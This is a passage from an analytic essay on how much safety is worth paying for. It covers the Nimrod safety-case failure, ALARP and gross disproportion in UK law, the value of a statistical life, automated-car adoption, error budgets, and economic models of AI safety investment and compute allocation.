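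In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people responsible for the safety case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

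The doubts are also hard to quantify. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that inventors usually supported their method with an example where it gave a sensible answer, but that the methods gave implausible answers in other cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state how confident they are, but leave that figure largely to expert judgment.

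Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that the developers of general-purpose AI models can write a complete safety case, because such a model may be used in a hospital, a chemical plant or a classroom, each with different hazards. They suggest working through representative applications in detail. Because it is poorly understood how these models reach their answers, the evidence would come mostly from random tests and from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think such evidence can support only very low confidence. Where more is at stake, they again favour a simple checker around the model.

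## How much safety is worth paying for

Even if engineers know how to make a system ten times safer and assessors can confirm the result, the owner may have a good reason not to pay for it. Version C of the claim is that enough effort is affordable and worthwhile. To judge this version, we have to compare the price of the next improvement with the harm it would prevent.

### The fourth cut

Suppose a company's machines will run for 10 million hours. Each failure does $100 million of damage, counting harm to everyone, and engineers can cut the failure rate tenfold for $50 million, as often as the company likes. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the company should expect 100 failures, costing $10 billion. The first cut prevents 90 of them and saves $9 billion. The second saves $900 million and the third $90 million. The fourth would save only $9 million, less than the $50 million it costs, so the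 company should stop after three cuts, at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The stopping point moves if failures do more damage or if each cut costs more than the last.

| Cut the rate to | Saving at $100 million per failure | Saving at $100 billion per failure | Price if constant | Price if it rises tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | $9 billion | $9 trillion | $50 million | $50 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | $900 million | $900 billion | $50 million | $500 million |
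| 10⁻⁸ | $90 million | $90 billion | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | $9 million | $9 billion | $50 million | $50 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | $900,000 | $900 million | $50 million | $500 billion |
| 10⁻¹¹ | $90,000 | $90 million | $50 million | $5 trillion |
| 10⁻¹² | $9,000 | $9 million | $50 million | $50 trillion |

If each tenfold cut in the risk of failure costs the same $50 million, three more cuts are worth making when a failure would do a thousand times as much damage. The company then spends $300 million on safety instead of $150 million, and the remaining expected loss is $10 million in both cases. On this assumption, very dangerous machines would be only moderately expensive to make safe.

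Assuming a constant price is optimistic, because rarer faults usually take more work to find. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate costs ten times as much as the last, the company should stop at 10⁻⁷ when a failure costs $100 million and at 10⁻⁸ when it costs $100 billion. In the second case, it will have spent $5.55 billion and still expect to lose $10 billion, so it should run the machines only if their benefits exceed $15.55 billion. Claim A could therefore be true of these machines even if claim C is false.

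### Gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law in most workplaces, takes its test from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE explains that the owner may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

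No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb under which a company should spend up to three times the value of the benefit where the risk is to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. If the damage in our example were all harm to people, a factor of ten would make the benefit of the fourth cut count as $90 million, and the company would have to pay the $50 million. With a factor of three, the benefit would count as only $27 million and the company could refuse.

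HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, preventing those casualties over the plant's 25 years is worth £9,283. The owner might reasonably have to spend up to ten times that, about £93,000, to eliminate the risk. This limit is low for such a terrible accident only because somebody has calculated that the explosion is very unlikely. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3 million.

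The owner's ability to pay doesn't affect how much safety the law requires. If it did, a nearly bankrupt plant could legally be more dangerous than a profitable one. In practice, inspectors mostly compare a company's precautions with its industry's accepted good practice, and the company cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid a measure that is already part of that practice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the UK government, argues that the rule's demands on the nuclear industry keep growing, because each new plant's precautions become good practice for the next one, whether or not the risk justifies them. In 2006, the regulator lowered its target doses of radiation because average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. The target for a member of the public is now 0.02 millisieverts a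 year, a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight.

The review gives the example of a reactor design that gained expensive air filters during its British assessment. The filters reduced the dose from its emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 millisievert a year, and a million people each received a ten-thousandth of it less, the usual risk estimate implies one fewer death every 200 years.

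The taskforce wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. It also points out that the courts have been inconsistent, since a Supreme Court judge called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In March 2026, ministers said they were implementing the review and expected to finish by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*). In September, the regulators were still reporting changes they had made or planned (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

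Estimates of rare accidents are often wrong, which is a good argument for some bias towards safety. But that bias doesn't help people who rely on a wrong estimate and spend the money on the wrong part. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup at 10⁻². If analysts give the program an implausibly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, C seems to cause all the risk. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, it and its backup both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. Halving C's failure rate would then reduce the total by about 5 percent, while halving the program's would reduce it by about 45 percent.

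### A price for small risks

American regulators usually compare costs and benefits without a multiplier, so they need a price for preventing a death, which they call the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

That is the US Department of Transportation's current official figure, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table of values it has since extended to 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes.

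We can use it to check whether the aviation limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours is too strict. Take the fleet that flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, with 150 people on each aircraft. A system that fails at exactly the limit would cause 0.1 crashes on average, and the expected loss of life would be worth

0.1 × 150 × $14.2 million = $213 million

Making the limit ten times stricter would save 90 percent of this, or about $1.92 per flight hour. If a manufacturer could meet the stricter limit for less than that, the current limit would be too lax for this system.

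This ignores that many of the deaths would be decades away. Economists usually *discount* future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. HSE's guidance sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year for costs but only 1.5 percent for health and safety, because people value safety more as they get richer. Preventing a death in 30 years then counts for 64 percent as much as preventing one today. At the higher rate, it would count for 36 percent.

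### Large disasters and other people's risks

The expected loss is the same for one accident that kills 1,000 people as for 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, but many people do not see the two as equivalent. HSE considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each, and it expects companies to take this into account. A regulator can account for this aversion by using a larger multiplier and keeping the rest of the calculation the same.

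Human extinction is harder to price, because no amount of money could compensate anyone for it. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and even a crude calculation supports spending a great deal. At $14.2 million for each of 8 billion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about $114 billion, without counting future generations. In a related comparison, the economist Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a pandemic that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of its people. Estimating the probability is usually a bigger problem than setting the price. If a measure reduces the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million, it is worth about $114 million instead of $114 billion, and nobody may be able to tell which figure is right.

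People also object that money cannot replace consent. A test pilot chooses a dangerous job and gets paid for it, but a child who lives beside a chemical plant did not choose the risk. Regulators partly answer this by limiting the risk to any one person, and a company may not exceed the limit however much money that would save. British inspectors consider the people most exposed, such as a child who is always at home in the nearest house. This protects individuals from extreme risks, but they still cannot refuse risks below the limit.

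The people who save money are not always the ones who bear the risk. Suppose a company would have to spend $60 million to prevent $50 million of harm to its neighbours. An economist could say that the company should keep the money, because it could pay the neighbours $50 million and still be $10 million better off. The neighbours can fairly reply that it has not offered to pay them. The argument is much stronger when the company does pay compensation, although this comes too late for anyone who has died.

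Safety measures can move risk from one group to another. HSE gives the example of protective platforms on scaffolding, which catch objects before they hit pedestrians but put the workers who build them at risk of falling. HSE says the company should not build the platforms if the risk to workers, even after sensible precautions, is greater than the risk to pedestrians without the platforms.

### Lives lost while waiting

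Making a system safer takes time, and people may die in the meantime because the system isn't in use. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for automated cars. One allowed them on American roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over about 15 years, and in all of them over about 30. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

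The most important assumption is that cars improve faster once they are in wide use. Suppose automated cars do a tenth of American driving, on which human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers prevent 400 of these deaths a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer prevent 3,600. If the 90 percent safer cars are ten years away whether or not the first cars are allowed on the road, waiting for them means 4,000 more deaths. But if early use makes them available after five years, allowing the first cars saves 5 × 400 + 5 × 3,600 = 20,000 lives over the decade, four-fifths of them because the cars improve faster.

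Developers might learn nearly as much from a small fleet and a good simulator, in which case waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths than the comparison suggests. The public might also turn against the technology after some early deaths, which the comparison did not model. Demonstrating a 10 percent improvement also takes billions of miles of driving, so a regulator who aims for "slightly safer" may admit cars that are slightly worse. And the people the cars kill will not be the people they save. These objections matter most when the improvement over human drivers is small, and much less for cars with an injury record as good as Waymo's.

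Delaying nuclear power stations also does harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C in Somerset could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. A regulator who asks for another year of analysis cannot take those emissions into account, because the law covers only the risks that the plant's owner controls. The taskforce thinks the government should consider the emissions when it decides what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. This seems right, since somebody ought to compare the danger from emissions with the danger from the plant.

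### A budget for failure

Companies that run internet services decide in advance how much failure to accept. If a service is meant to work 99.9 percent of the time, its *error budget* is 0.1 percent, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, the service's programmers may release new features, which could break something. Once the budget runs out, they stop releasing features and work on reliability.

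*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by engineers at Google, calls 100 percent reliability the wrong target for almost any service. One reason is that users cannot notice the difference. If someone's home connection works 99 percent of the time, raising a service from 99.99 to 100 percent means it works for that person 99 percent of the time instead of 98.99. The other reason is that about 70 percent of Google's outages came from changes to running systems, so a company that allowed no failures could hardly change anything. The book also calculates that going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth $900 in extra revenue to a service that earns $1 million.

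The aviation limit is also an error budget, but nobody can manage an airliner by it, because error budgets work where failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to recover from. An internet team can track its 43 minutes of downtime and slow its releases before it has used them all. The fleet in the earlier example has a budget of a tenth of a crash for each critical system, so the first crash exceeds it tenfold.

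### What AI developers have reason to spend

An internet company loses revenue when its service is down, so it has good reason to pay for reliability. A company whose product harms strangers may pay for little of the harm. Suppose the company in the first example pays for only a fifth of the damage from each failure. The third cut still saves society $90 million, but it saves the company only $18 million, so the company stops at 10⁻⁷ and has ten times as many failures as it should. Liability law can make companies pay for more of the harm, but only up to what they own. A company worth $10 billion that does $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 1 percent of it.

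Two recent theoretical papers examine spending on AI safety, though neither tests its conclusions against what companies have spent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training, with diminishing returns.

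The provider's training helps every agency, but the provider negotiates its fee with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose more training would cost the provider $5 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If it can recover 40 percent of the savings through fees, it receives $4 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training, although the agencies together would have paid for it. In one version of the model, a provider that can claim half the benefit collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Agencies that do their own training make up the difference, so their customers are no less safe, but the industry pays more than it needs to.

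Tsoy also finds that competing agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. This is not necessarily too much investment for society. His main measure of welfare adds profits to customers' gains from the products, but leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, where the gap between private and social costs is probably largest.

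In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces the total investment in safety, but a very strict one can make the business unprofitable, so the provider leaves the market. Changing how the existing liability is split between the provider and the agencies changes only the fees, because the provider passes on its share through them.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers catastrophe, but assumes that a regulator rather than the developer decides what to spend. The developer starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. It takes 18 months to develop AI that is better than the top human experts. The regulator moves computing power into safety research, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months.

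In the main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of service, and the developer does more of the extra safety research early so that its results protect people for longer. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a more hopeful starting figure. Both starting figures are assumptions based on people's judgments of the risk.

Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power for safety work. Slowing research gives safety work more time, but it delays the better service customers would get from the finished AI. If customers could use most of the computing power that research no longer needed, taking computing power from them now would be the smaller loss. Otherwise, research should give up some too. One leading developer's accounts suggest that research already uses so large a share that slowing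 it would be the smaller loss in either case.

In this model, the regulator can delay the most capable AI but cannot decide against building it, because the deadline represents a rival who might build it first. A regulator who was free to refuse could weigh the benefits of the finished AI against a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, and would very probably not let anyone build it.
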